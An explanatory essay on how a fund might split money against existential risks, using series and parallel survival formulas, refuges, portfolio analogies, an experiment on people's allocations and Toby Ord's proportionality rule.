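# Spreading effort or strengthening the core: how to divide work against existential risk

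## What is being compared

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished these threats from ordinary dangers and warned that ordinary risk management does not work on them. His definition, as quoted by Nick D and Rob S (2019), in *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the loss must be permanent, a plague that killed half the world would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered over the next two centuries, even though it would be among the worst disasters in history.

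People disagree about how large the danger is. The Economist once wrote that extinction "requires getting rid of everyone", and that diseases and wars do not do this. A reply to that article, the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, puts the natural risk to the species at not much more than one in a million per year and the risk from human activity far above that. It adds that a war could leave survivors too weak to get through the next disaster. If this is roughly right, the danger is worth spending money to reduce, and the question is how to divide that money. One option is to spread the effort, whether over many dangers, over many methods, or by establishing a spare population elsewhere. The other is to concentrate it on the largest danger and on making civilisation on Earth safer.

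### A fund with three proposals on its desk

Suppose a fund has $1 billion and its only aim is to raise the survival probability, which is the chance that humanity gets through a given period without an existential catastrophe. The period here is the next hundred years. Suppose also that the fund's advisers put the risk over that period at 10 per cent for an engineered pandemic, and at 1 per cent each for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, supervolcanoes and asteroids. These numbers are made up for the example.

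One group of applicants wants the whole billion for pandemic work. Another wants $200 million for each of the five smaller dangers. The third wants to build a refuge, a sealed settlement that grows its own food and makes its own air, where a few thousand people could wait out a catastrophe outside. Nick D and Rob S, who disagreed about whether such refuges belong on Earth or in space, estimated that one on Earth for 4,000 families would cost about $250,000 per family, or the fund's whole billion. That estimate is the price of a very large office building divided by 4,000. It leaves out food and power, so the true cost would be higher.

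The fund exists to protect civilisation as it now stands on Earth. Everything else depends on this core asset, including the builders and suppliers of any refuge. Nick D and Rob S describe the planet and its biosphere as "the single point of failure for our human civilization", using an engineer's term for a part whose breakdown stops the whole machine.

The pandemic is the main risk in this example, meaning the largest single source of existential risk on a given set of estimates. A different set of estimates can yield a different main risk. The best-known set comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. According to a commenter on Newberry's forum post *Mitigating x-risk through modularity*, Ord ranks unaligned AI first (roughly, AI systems with goals at odds with human ones), followed by engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers at about the same level, with nuclear war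 and climate change notably lower. Ord warns readers to rely on his figures only for the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* repeats this caveat and raises the worry that people will anchor on the numbers anyway. A fund that concentrates on the main risk therefore depends partly on its own ranking being right.

Two events are independent when one happening doesn't change the probability of the other. An asteroid strike and a laboratory leak are almost entirely independent, but a nuclear war and the collapse of international disease control clearly are not. When dangers are independent, we can multiply the chances of surviving each to get the chance of surviving them all.

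Marginal return is the extra risk reduction from the next unit of money or work. Suppose the first $500 million of pandemic work would cut the total risk by 0.8 percentage points, and the next $500 million by only 0.4, because the best projects get funded first. Suppose also that the first $500 million spent on the five smaller dangers would cut it by 0.5. The fund then does better by splitting the billion (1.3 points) than by giving it all to pandemics (1.2 points), even though pandemics are by far the larger danger. If the second $500 million of pandemic work cut the risk by 0.6 instead, giving it all to pandemics would be better. A related term, tractability, is how much a risk falls for a given increase in effort. A large risk can have low tractability, and then its size is a poor guide to where the money should go.

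### Three different things called diversification

In this debate, "diversification" refers to at least three policies, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

Spreading across risks means dividing effort among several sources of catastrophe, as the applicants with the five smaller dangers propose. But success against one danger does not make up for failure against another, so even a perfect asteroid defence would save nobody if a pandemic killed everyone.

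Spreading across methods means using several means against the same source of catastrophe. The fund could spend its whole billion on pandemics and still do this by paying for laboratory safety rules, early detection of new diseases, and vaccines that factories can produce quickly. One method can then make up for the failure of another. For example, a vaccine may stop an outbreak that the safety rules failed to prevent.

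A backup is a separate population or store that could continue civilisation if the core asset failed. It changes what is left after a catastrophe, but not the probability of the catastrophe. The Oxford Uehiro Centre considers this its distinctive strength, because most prevention work addresses one particular danger, while a refuge might help against dangers that nobody has thought of.

The categories can overlap. Nick D and Rob S would like many countries to build refuges, each to its own design, so that no single flaw affects them all. These refuges would be backups, and their different designs would also spread effort across methods. But anyone who says "we should diversify" still needs to say which kind of diversification they mean, because a fund could sensibly want several methods of reducing pandemic risk but no asteroid work and no refuge.

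### Why investors diversify

Much of the appeal of spreading comes from finance, where the case for it is strong and quite exact. Take a share with an expected return of 5 per cent a year and a standard deviation of 20 per cent (the standard deviation measures how far returns typically stray from the average, and its square is the variance). Now divide the same money equally among *n* such shares. If each has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, then

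variance of the portfolio = σ² × [1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × ρ]

while the expected return stays at 5 per cent. With 25 independent shares, ρ is zero and the standard deviation falls from 20 per cent to 4. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to about 14.4 per cent, and no number of further shares will bring it below about 14.1, because the shares keep going down together.

So correlation matters more than the number of assets, and even a portfolio of just two kinds can be well diversified. *Diversification is not a free lunch* points out that the common American mix of 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds hardly looks diversified. Yet it held up partly because shares and bonds moved in opposite directions through a long period in which central banks cut interest rates at every downturn.

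An investor prefers lower variance because losses hurt more than equal gains help. Losing half their savings may mean losing their house, while gaining the same amount would only mean a nicer one. Spreading investments removes some of the worst outcomes without lowering the expected return, so it has almost no downside.

The fund is in a different position. It cares about one outcome with two values, catastrophe or no catastrophe, and it wants the probability of catastrophe as low as possible. Suppose programme A is certain to cut the risk by 1 percentage point. Programme B has an even chance of cutting it by 2.4 points and an even chance of achieving nothing, so on average it cuts the risk by 1.2. A cautious investor offered the same gamble in money might well take A. The fund should take B, since the survival probability, counting in the doubt about whether B works, is higher with B. If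 returns stay proportional to spending, dividing the money equally gives 1.1, which is better than A and worse than B. That will always happen under proportional returns, because an average of two numbers cannot beat the larger one. The steadiness that the investor would pay for has no value to the fund at all. (A donor who wants to feel sure of having made some difference may value it, but that is a wish about the donor and not about the survival of humanity.)

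There is another disanalogy, and I suspect it causes more confusion.

An investor chooses which shares to own, and can put less money at stake in each company by investing in six instead of one. Dividing a fund's budget among six existential dangers does not reduce humanity's exposure in this way. Humanity did not choose these dangers and faces pandemics, war and asteroids whatever the fund does, with everything at stake in each.

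The fund may still have good reasons to spread its effort rather than concentrate it, such as falling marginal returns, methods that can work when others fail, or a population that would outlive the core asset. But it has to give those reasons, because the investor's reason for spreading doesn't apply to it.

### Eggs and baskets

Backups come closest to what the investor does, because they move some of what is at risk to another place. They are also how the proverb about eggs and baskets entered the subject. If a dozen eggs are in one basket, with a 10 per cent chance that someone drops it, the expected number of unbroken eggs is 10.8. Splitting them evenly between two baskets, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being dropped, doesn't change that number. It lowers the chance of losing every egg from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but raises the chance of losing at least some from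 10 per cent to 19 per cent. Splitting the eggs therefore helps someone who needs at least one egg but hurts someone who needs all twelve.

Advocates of space settlement have always meant the former. The Economist article traces the image to Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote in the 1950s that humanity had "too many eggs in one rather fragile basket". Engdahl's *Space Quotes to Ponder* attributes a very similar line to another science-fiction writer, Robert Heinlein, from an undated speech, so it is hard to say who used it first. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, in *J. Richard Gott III*, made a statistical argument instead. If humanity is now somewhere in the middle 95 per cent of its history, then its past 200,000 years imply a future of between 5,100 and 7.8 million years, and colonies off the Earth would improve the odds by "giving ourselves more chances". Elon Musk, in *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary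 Species*, describes two paths, one of which is to stay on Earth until some eventual extinction event. That event could be very distant, since The Economist gives the Earth about a billion habitable years, so a fund could accept Musk's premise in full and still spend this century's money on Earth.

The link to finance came early. When the physicist Stephen Hawking called for space colonies as insurance against a man-made virus, Techdirt's *Stephen Hawking* (2001) explained the idea as portfolio theory applied to habitats. The Space Review's *The top three reasons for humans in space* also treats the proverb and the investor's "diversify your portfolio" as the same principle.

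The best early objection appears in Prospect's *Will humans colonise space?* (2001), an exchange of letters between Jim and Mike. Jim wants humanity "to diversify its risk" with bases on the Moon and Mars. Mike answers that two or three baskets are not much of an improvement if they all sit "in the middle of the same highway". He is worried about common cause, where one event defeats several protections or populations at once. Jim has the stronger case on asteroids, since a single asteroid hits a single planet and Mars is never closer than about 35 million miles. Mike is right about a nearby supernova, because the extra bases would be useless against it. Mike also says that people with the technology to shield Mars from impacts could use it to shield the Earth, and so would not need Mars. He would rather stockpile food and dig shelters.

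Newberry's post on modularity separates the argument from space settlement. It presents a general strategy of "decorrelating risks, as opposed to minimising them", so that a disaster in one part of civilisation need not reach the others. The rival strategy is to make the disaster less likely, which Newberry sums up as "don't drop the basket full of eggs". Settling Mars is one of many ways to decorrelate risks, and Newberry rightly objects that space advocates move from "we should avoid putting all our eggs in one basket" to "we should settle space" as if these were the same claim. Newberry then assesses backups against each danger, and finds them promising against some and unlikely to work against others, including unaligned AI.

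### The soundness condition

A common-sense reply to all this is that diversification helps only once the primary position is sound. This report calls this claim the soundness condition. The name does not come from any founding text, though several writers have said similar things. Hawking, in *Abandon Earth—Or Face Extinction*, hopes that humanity can "avoid dropping the basket until we have spread the load". That gives an order of events, but Hawking plainly wants the spreading to go ahead while the danger on Earth is still high. In a reply to an earlier call of Hawking's, cjohnson (2006), in *Let's Go Screw Up Some Other Planets!*, says that people have "no business spreading out more until we've grown up as a species". This is a moral objection, and someone could accept it while believing that a colony would lower the risk of extinction.

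Testing the soundness condition requires defining "sound" before looking at the results. Otherwise a defender can explain away every case where diversification helped by saying that the position must have been sound already. Defining a sound position as one where the next dollar does more good elsewhere makes the claim true by definition, so it gives no guidance. A more substantive version is that while the main risk stays above a stated level, such as 5 per cent over the century, moving a dollar from diversification to reducing the main risk or to the general safety of the core asset raises the probability of survival.

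Two simple examples support opposite conclusions about the soundness condition. Suppose first that the risks are independent and the fund could remove one of its 1 per cent dangers entirely. Ignoring the other small dangers, this raises the survival probability by 0.9 percentage points if the main risk is 10 per cent, but by only 0.5 if the main risk is 50 per cent, because half the time the main risk would have ended everything anyway. Spreading across risks is therefore worth more when the main risk is low, as the soundness condition suggests. Now suppose a refuge has a 10 per cent chance of carrying civilisation on if the core asset fails. The refuge adds 0.2 points if the chance of failure is 2 per cent and 2 points if it is 20 per cent, so it is worth more when the core is likely to fail, which is the opposite of what the soundness condition suggests. This assumes that the refuge works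 equally well in both cases, but one that gets its spare parts, fuel and new residents from a civilisation already in trouble may have much less than a 10 per cent chance by the time anyone needs it.

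## Find out how the risks combine

The soundness condition gave the right answer for a small danger beside a large one but the wrong one for a refuge, because the two are connected to the main risk in different ways. Removing the asteroid risk helps only if humanity also survives everything else, while a refuge helps only if something else has gone wrong. Engineers have a formula for each arrangement, and together the two formulas determine exactly when the soundness condition holds.

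### Risks in series

Risks in series are risks each of which is enough to end everything, so humanity must survive all of them. Suppose they are independent, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the chances of surviving each one over the period. Then the survival probability is

S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Humanity survives the first danger in a share s₁ of the ways the century could go. Because the dangers are independent, it survives the second in a share s₂ of those, so it survives both in a share s₁ × s₂ of all futures, and so on down the list. Engineers call this Lusser's law, and it makes a series system less reliable than its least reliable part. The fund's six dangers, one of 10 per cent and five of 1 per cent, give a survival chance of 0.90 × 0.99⁵, or 85.6 per cent. The total risk is therefore 14.4 per cent. Adding the risks gives 15 per cent because it counts twice the futures in which two dangers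 would each have been fatal.

Multiplying the chances of surviving each threat on a long list can give a very small chance of surviving them all. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) treats every survival rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each threat, so the average is one half and the chance of surviving N threats is 2⁻ᴺ, or about one in a thousand for ten threats. But much of this pessimism comes from the starting assumption, since relabelling one threat as two would halve the calculated chance of survival without changing the actual danger.

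Using a single survival probability also means treating all existential catastrophes as equally bad. *Total existential risk*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can), argues that this is usually fair. A permanent collapse may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but either is incalculably worse than a future in which humanity fulfils its potential. The entry makes exceptions for catastrophes that create suffering on an astronomical scale and for technologies such as AI, which add to the risk but could also help humanity reach that potential.

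### A 90 per cent risk beside a 10 per cent risk

Suppose humanity must survive two independent dangers in turn, one with a 90 per cent chance of wiping it out and the other with a 10 per cent chance. The probability of surviving both is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent. Removing the small risk raises it to 10 per cent, a gain of 1 percentage point. Removing the large risk raises it to 90 per cent, a gain of 81 points, although the large risk is only nine times as probable as the small one.

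The figure of 81 is the ratio of the two risks' odds. A risk's odds are its probability divided by the chance of surviving it, which gives 9 for the large risk and 1/9 for the small one. For small risks the odds and the probability are nearly the same, so people often compare the probabilities directly. *A critique of the precipice* does this with a 1 in 6 risk from AI and a 1 in 100,000 risk from asteroids, and concludes that removing the first is at least 17,000 times more valuable. The ratio of their odds is 20,000.

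Now suppose someone first cuts the large risk from 90 per cent to 10. The chance of survival rises to 81 per cent. Removing the small risk then raises it to 90 per cent, a gain of 9 points compared with 1 point before.

This falls short of proving the soundness condition. Removing the small risk multiplies the survival probability by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, whether the main risk is high or low, because the main risk only changes the number being multiplied. The order of the work doesn't change the final probability either. Survival goes from 9 to 10 to 90 per cent if the small risk is removed first, and from 9 to 81 to 90 if the main risk is reduced first. Under this formula, a fund that is sure to finish both jobs has no reason to start with the larger one. It does have a reason if the money might run out halfway, because being left at 81 per cent is much better than being left at 10.

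The example is also unusual because the fund can remove a risk completely. Suppose it can reduce either risk by only a small amount *x*. Reducing the first risk raises the chance of survival from s₁ × s₂ to (s₁ + *x*) × s₂, a gain of *x* × s₂. Reducing the second gains *x* × s₁. For equal absolute cuts, then, the gain from reducing each risk is inversely proportional to the chance of surviving it. In the example, cutting the 90 per cent risk by one percentage point adds 0.9 points of survival, while the same cut to the 10 per cent risk adds 0.1.

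Cuts are seldom equally cheap, of course. If the next dollar would cut the first risk by a₁ and the second by a₂, it does more good on the first when

a₁ / s₁ > a₂ / s₂

This is the exact sense in which the soundness condition holds for risks in series. The larger the main risk, the smaller s₁ and the larger the left-hand side, so a bad position does favour work on the main risk. But no level of the main risk can make the condition true without some assumption about tractability. Suppose the fund's billion would cut the 90 per cent risk by only 0.1 points, because nobody knows what to do about it, and the 10 per cent risk by 5 points. The first cut raises the chance of survival by 0.09 points and the second by 0.5, so the fund should work on the small risk even though the large one will probably cause an existential catastrophe. The same can happen near the 5 per cent threshold used to illustrate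 the soundness condition. With a main risk of 10 per cent and another of 1 per cent, cutting the first by 0.2 points adds less to the chance of survival than cutting the second by 0.3 points.

*A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* applies the rule to a person choosing a job. It puts the risks at 90 per cent for AI, 10 per cent for biological dangers and 1 per cent for asteroids. The person is good at asteroid and virus work but not at AI. Looking at each cause separately, they would never choose AI. Under the rule, they should choose biology over AI only if they can cut the biological risk by more than nine times as much as the AI risk. According to the post, doubt about the probabilities changes little if the doubts about different risks are independent, because one can then use average values. A commenter objected that many doubts affect several risks at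 once, such as doubt about how likely humanity is to recover after a collapse. That seems right, and it makes the rule less exact.

### How people divide the money

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide a whole budget among independent risks in series and then tested whether people find it. They assume that survival of each risk rises in proportion to the money spent on it, and that the budget is too small to remove any risk completely. They divide the present chance of surviving a risk by the amount that a unit of money would add to it, and call the result the risk's complacency. It has a simple meaning: it is the sum of money that would double the chance of surviving that risk. The risk with the lowest complacency gets money first, until its complacency has risen to that of the next, and from then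 on they share. If *k* risks end up receiving part of a budget *T*, risk *i* receives

vᵢ = T/k + (average complacency of those k risks − complacency of risk i)

Suppose the budget is $100 million, and spending all of it on either of two risks would add 40 percentage points to the chance of surviving that risk. The chance is now 20 per cent for the first and 50 per cent for the second, so the complacencies are $50 million and $125 million. The formula gives $87.5 million to the first and $12.5 million to the second. Humanity then has a 55 per cent chance of surviving each risk and about a 30.3 per cent chance of surviving both. An even split would give 28 per cent, and spending everything on the first risk would give 30 per cent.

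Here a split beats both extremes, even though the returns on each risk are proportional, because when risks are in series, progress on one makes progress on the other more valuable. A split could not beat both extremes in the fund's earlier choice between two programmes, where the gains added up.

But with two risks, the split is best only if the budget is larger than the gap between their complacencies, which real budgets rarely are. Suppose the fund's billion would cut the pandemic risk by 2 points or the asteroid risk by half a point. The complacencies are then $45 billion and $198 billion, so the fund would need more than $153 billion before it gave anything to asteroids. On these assumptions, a small fund should concentrate on one risk. Falling returns could change that, and Elga and colleagues admit that proportional returns are unrealistic in most cases.

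In the experiment, Americans recruited online played the director of an organisation with a hypothetical $100 million to divide among three risks. In the first round, 783 people passed an attention check, and each solved 6 of 120 problems. They divided the money too evenly. On a measure of evenness that runs from 0 to about 1.1 for three risks, the best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Averaging may account for part of this gap, since people who each favour a different risk can have an even allocation on average.

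The second finding is more directly relevant to the soundness condition. Participants paid attention to how much their money could achieve, but too little to how likely humanity already was to survive each risk. In a simple model fitted to their choices, the weight on survival was 0.97, but the best allocations would need 3.63. The weight on what money could achieve was much closer to the best value, at 2.39 compared with 2.98.

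Elga and colleagues then tried two ways of improving people's allocations. They described the problems to 797 new participants in terms of surviving each disaster, and told another 492 how many times higher the chance of surviving each disaster would be if the whole budget went to it. Neither change improved the allocations, and 59 per cent of the people given the multiplying factors failed the attention check, up from 35 per cent. The researchers recommend showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall existential risk, so that nobody has to multiply in their head. That seems sensible whatever the size of the risks, although the participants were members of the public, and policymakers might do better.

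### How much this matters on real estimates

The paper's best example is a choice between raising the chance of surviving one catastrophe from 4 to 9 per cent and raising the chance of surviving another from 40 to 80 per cent. The first is better, because it makes the chance of surviving both 3.6 per cent (9 per cent of 40), while the second makes it 3.2 per cent (4 per cent of 80). Few people think humanity's prospects are nearly this bad. When Elga presented the work on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter, Vasco, pointed out that one of its illustrations began with a survival probability of 0.0774 per cent. Vasco argued that if no risk is above 10 per cent, the chance of surviving each one is close to 1, and the total gain is roughly the sum of the separate reductions in risk. A donor can then look for the largest reduction per dollar.

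Elga largely agreed. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90 and 99 per cent, a cut to the first risk is worth 10 per cent more than an equal cut to the second. If the chances are 80 and 99 per cent, it is worth about 24 per cent more. He called the difference modest for risks that humanity has a better than 90 per cent chance of surviving. He also pointed to Appendix D of Ord's *The Precipice*, which discusses this dependence on baseline survival and observes that it makes very little difference when all risks are very close to zero.

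Ord's estimates fall in the modest range. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* gives them as about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers from human activity and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. The same absolute cut in risk is then worth 11 per cent more for AI than for nuclear war, and 7 per cent more than for unforeseen dangers. Ord says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. A programme that removes a tenth of a risk does three times as much good if the risk is three times as large, so errors in the estimates matter far more to a fund using his numbers than an 11 per cent correction does.

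For somebody who puts the main risk at 50 per cent, reducing it is worth about twice as much as an equal cut to a 1 per cent danger. At 90 per cent, it is worth about ten times as much. So people disagree over whether to "fix the main thing first" partly because they disagree about how large the main risk is.

### Adding hazards instead of multiplying chances

Statisticians often write the same formula in terms of hazard, the rate at which a danger strikes those who have survived so far. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the total hazard *H*, and the survival probability is

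S = e⁻ᴴ

where *e* is about 2.718. *Gaussian process regression for survival data with competing risks* (2013) sets out this relation for cases where several things can end a life. When the risks are independent, their survival chances multiply and so their hazards add. On this scale the 90 per cent risk has a hazard of 2.30 and the 10 per cent risk one of 0.105, which makes the large risk about 22 times the small one.

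Cutting *H* from 3 to 2 raises survival from 5.0 to 13.5 per cent, a gain of 8.6 percentage points before rounding. Cutting it from 1 to 0 raises survival from 36.8 to 100 per cent, a gain of 63 points. Each one-unit cut multiplies survival by 2.718, but the cut from 1 to 0 adds over seven times as many points as the cut from 3 to 2.

Work is worth more once the total hazard is low, but this doesn't support the soundness condition, because the formula contains only the total. At a hazard of 3, removing one unit adds 8.6 points, whether the unit comes from the main risk or the small ones. So if near-certain doom is a reason to ignore the small risks, it is equally a reason not to start on the main one. The choice between them should depend on how much hazard a dollar removes from each.

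### When the risks are not independent

All of this assumes that the risks are independent, and *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises the field for treating them as nearly separate "cause areas", in *The Precipice* and elsewhere. The criticism is a little harsh on Ord. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, quotes him as expecting "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". According to the notes, he also recommends doing the calculation with independent risks, then with risks that coincide as much as possible, and then as little as possible, to see how the answer changes.

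With risks of 90 and 10 per cent, the value of removing the smaller one depends heavily on how they combine. If they are independent, removing it raises the chance of survival by 1 percentage point. If the smaller risk strikes only in futures where the larger one does too, removing it gains nothing. If the two never strike in the same future, the chance of survival starts at zero and removing the smaller risk raises it by 10 points. Positive correlation, which Ord thinks is the usual case, therefore makes work on the smaller risk less valuable than the product formula implies.

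*Gaussian process regression for survival data with competing risks* explains that when risks are dependent, removing one changes the hazard from the others. Suppose reckless governments make both nuclear war and laboratory accidents more likely. The futures saved by preventing a war are then more likely than others to have reckless governments, and so more likely to have an accident. Preventing the war therefore helps less than it would if the two risks were independent. Making governments less reckless would reduce both risks.

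### Protections in parallel

Protections in parallel are protections all of which must fail before everything is lost. If they fail independently with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the chance that all of them fail is the product of these numbers, and so

S = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A backup for Earth improves the odds of survival more when Earth is more likely to fail. Suppose Earth has a 20 per cent chance of failing and an independent backup has a 50 per cent chance. The chance of losing both is 10 per cent, so the backup raises the chance of survival from 80 to 90 per cent. If Earth's chance of failing is only 2 per cent, the same backup raises the chance of survival from 98 to 99 per cent.

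As with the refuge in the earlier example, the soundness condition is reversed, so the backup is worth less the safer Earth is. If someone waited for Earth to become safe before building the backup, it would be nearly useless by then. The proportional effect is again the same, but here it applies to the chance of loss, which the backup halves in both cases. All this assumes that the backup can survive whatever destroys Earth, since there is no gain if the same event destroys both.

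Parallel protections can be very effective if they fail independently. *Survival Strategies* (2008) considers data on a hard drive that has a fixed probability of surviving each year. A single drive is certain to fail eventually, because its yearly chances of survival multiply. The paper proposes adding another independent copy every year. The owner also replaces any drives that fail, so the second year begins with two working drives, the third with three, and so on. If each drive has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year, the data have about an 89 per cent chance of surviving for ever, while a single drive has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years. It would be much harder to copy a civilisation in this way.

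A backup also makes work on Earth less valuable. With the 50 per cent backup in place, cutting Earth's chance of failure from 20 to 19 per cent cuts the chance of losing everything from 10 to 9.5 per cent, a gain of only half a point. Efforts in parallel, like these, make each other less valuable, while efforts in series make each other more valuable. Still, taking one point off the backup's own chance of failure would gain only 0.2 points. For equal absolute improvements, it is better to strengthen whichever protection is already more reliable, which will usually be Earth. So a defender of the core can lose the argument about soundness and still have a good case for spending on Earth, if improvements there are cheap enough.

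Dangers can also be in parallel. *Combination existential risks* (Brennan, 2019) describes cases where extinction requires two events, where several stresses wear a population down, or where one event makes another deadly. Suppose a war with a probability of 20 per cent and an independent plague with a probability of 5 per cent would end humanity only if both happened. The joint risk is 1 per cent, and preventing either event removes all of it. The fund should prevent whichever is cheaper to prevent, even if it is the less likely one. Preventing the other as well would not reduce the risk from this combination any further.

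### Telling which arrangement one faces

The title of Wang, Baum and Critcher (2023), *Needing everything (or just one thing) to go right*, states the distinction. Applying it means taking two things that could go wrong and asking what would be left if only one of them did.

| What goes wrong | Two risks in series (pandemic, asteroid) | Two protections in parallel (Earth, independent backup) |
|---|---|---|
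| Neither | Humanity survives | Humanity survives |
| Only the first | Everything is lost | Humanity survives |
| Only the second | Everything is lost | Humanity survives |
| Both | Everything is lost | Everything is lost |

A quicker way to check is to imagine that the main risk has already struck with full force. If the other project would then be worthless, as asteroid defence would be after a pandemic that killed everyone, it is in series with the main risk, and a high main risk counts against it. If the project would then be the only thing that matters, it is in parallel, and a high main risk counts in its favour.

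Most real plans contain both arrangements. The fund's six dangers are in series with one another, and a refuge would be in parallel with Earth as a whole. If *b* is the chance that the refuge carries civilisation on after Earth fails, then

S = s(Earth) + [1 − s(Earth)] × b

With the fund's figures and a *b* of 50 per cent, the refuge raises the chance of survival from 85.6 to 92.8 per cent. Removing one of the 1 per cent dangers would add 0.86 percentage points without the refuge and 0.43 with it. The fund should repeat the test for each danger and each date, because a refuge may survive one danger but not another, and a settlement that depends on Earth now may not in fifty years.

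## Decide how much goes to the largest risk

The formula for risks in series gives the value of cutting each risk by a stated amount but not the cost, and a fund needs some view of the cost to decide how to divide its money. For people without such a view, Toby Ord proposes the principle of proportionality in *The Precipice*. When a set of risks are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which is more tractable, the ideal world portfolio gives each risk money in proportion to its share of the total risk.

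This spreads money across risks, which conflicts with the soundness condition. If the main risk is 90 per cent and another is 10, Ord's rule still gives a tenth of the money to the smaller one. Whether that is sensible depends on how quickly the returns to spending fall.

### Where the proportions come from

The rule follows if returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of the money spent on a risk removes the same amount of it, a fixed fraction of its original size. Going from $10 million to $20 million then achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, at a tenth of the price. If p is the size of a risk, x the money already going to it and t its tractability, the next dollar cuts the risk in proportion to

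t × p / x

A budget does the most good when the next dollar would achieve the same on each risk, since otherwise moving a dollar from one risk to another would help. For two risks, this means t₁p₁/x₁ = t₂p₂/x₂, where p is the probability of each risk, t is its tractability and x is the amount spent on it. If the tractabilities are equal, then x₁/x₂ = p₁/p₂. With risks of 9 and 3 per cent and $400 million to spend, the larger risk gets $300 million and the smaller gets $100 million.

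Why would returns be logarithmic? Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from a problem that looks nothing like this. Some fixed sum will solve it completely, and anything less will achieve nothing. But nobody knows the sum, even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test of such ignorance, he suggests that no tenfold range of costs should have more than a 30 per cent chance of containing the answer. If belief is spread evenly over a logarithmic scale from a lowest plausible cost x to a highest plausible cost y, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

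log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose solving a problem might cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion, with a 25 per cent chance that the true cost lies within each factor of ten. Each doubling of the money then adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, whether it goes from $100 million to $200 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. Success still comes all at once when spending reaches the true cost, but because we don't know that cost, the expected return on each extra dollar falls smoothly as spending grows.

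The actual results of a field with many separate problems can follow the same logarithmic curve. Cotton-Barratt assumes that each order of magnitude of difficulty contains about the same number of problems, and that a problem's difficulty is unrelated to the benefit of solving it. Solving all the problems at one level then takes about ten times as much work as solving those at the level below, for roughly the same benefit. The pattern roughly holds even if people know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. In a simple model with 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before, the marginal return after 1,000 units of work was about a quarter of the marginal return after 200, compared with a fifth if returns were exactly logarithmic. The approximation is worst at the beginning and end of a field, and it fails if one discovery matters far more than all the rest.

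The best split depends on how quickly returns fall. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy treats returns as "logarithmic by default", but in 2021 it used a curve that falls more slowly for GiveWell, which mostly recommends global health charities. On that curve, the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/x^0.375 rather than 1/x. The best spending on a risk is then proportional to the risk raised to the power 1/0.375, or about 2.7, so a risk three times as large should get about 19 times as much money. Health charities may be a poor guide to existential risk, but anyone who thinks returns fall slowly there too should concentrate spending much more than Ord's rule suggests.

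### Ninety per cent against ten

So far the calculation has added up the cuts in risk, which is nearly right when every risk is small. For large risks in series, the product formula showed that a cut is worth more the lower the chance, s, of surviving that risk. Dividing each cut by s makes the best spending proportional to p/s, the risk's odds. For the 90 and 10 per cent risks, this splits spending 81 to 1, where Ord's rule splits it 9 to 1. Out of a billion dollars, the smaller risk would get about $12 million instead of $100 million.

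These shares hold only for small changes in the risks. If work on the main risk reduced it to 50 per cent, its odds would fall from 9:1 to 1:1, and the best split would become 9:1.

The jump from 9 to 81 also depends on the assumption that doubling the money removes the same fraction of a 90 per cent risk as of a 10 per cent risk. Ord suggests in an endnote that it instead takes about the same resources to change the odds of any event by a given factor. If so, cutting a risk by one percentage point takes the fewest resources when the risk is near 50 per cent, and more when it is 90 per cent. Suppose some effort lowers the odds of either risk by 1 per cent. The chance of surviving the larger risk then rises by about 0.9 per cent of its former value, and the chance of surviving the smaller by about 0.1 per cent, so the ratio is back to 9 to 1. In general, the two corrections cancel exactly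 for small changes, because the low chance of surviving a large risk makes each percentage-point cut more valuable but also harder to achieve, in the same proportion.

So a reader who accepts Ord's heuristic about odds should divide the money in proportion to the plain probabilities, even when the main risk is very high. Both the heuristic and the assumption behind the 81 to 1 ratio are guesses about how hard risks are to change, and the difference between them matters a good deal to anyone who thinks doom is likely.

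### The missing estimate of tractability

Ord leaves tractability out because he offers his rule for cases in which "we have no idea which is more tractable". He also warns that even perfect estimates of the probabilities would not settle which risks deserve the most attention. The four critics who compared the risks from AI and asteroids still think he gave up on tractability too easily. He devotes a good part of the book to the size of each risk and hardly any of it to how far money would reduce it, although priorities depend on both. The critics accept that this may have been a reasonable choice, given how hard tractability is to estimate, but they wanted him to argue for it.

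The critics also object that Ord credits the rule to Cotton-Barratt, where they found only an unproved conjecture. Cotton-Barratt conjectures that if people know the benefit of solving each problem but not its difficulty, they should work on all the problems in parallel, with resources in proportion to the benefits. I think this is the weaker criticism, because the rule follows from his formula for a problem of unknown difficulty. In that formula, the chance of success from the next dollar is 1/(zw), where z is the amount already spent on the problem and w is the width of the plausible range of difficulty on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this chance by the benefit and setting the results equal across problems makes spending proportional to benefit whenever the widths are the same. This proves the rule for a budget divided once, in advance, if spending on every problem falls within its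 plausible range. But it assumes that people are equally ignorant about all the risks, which is doubtful.

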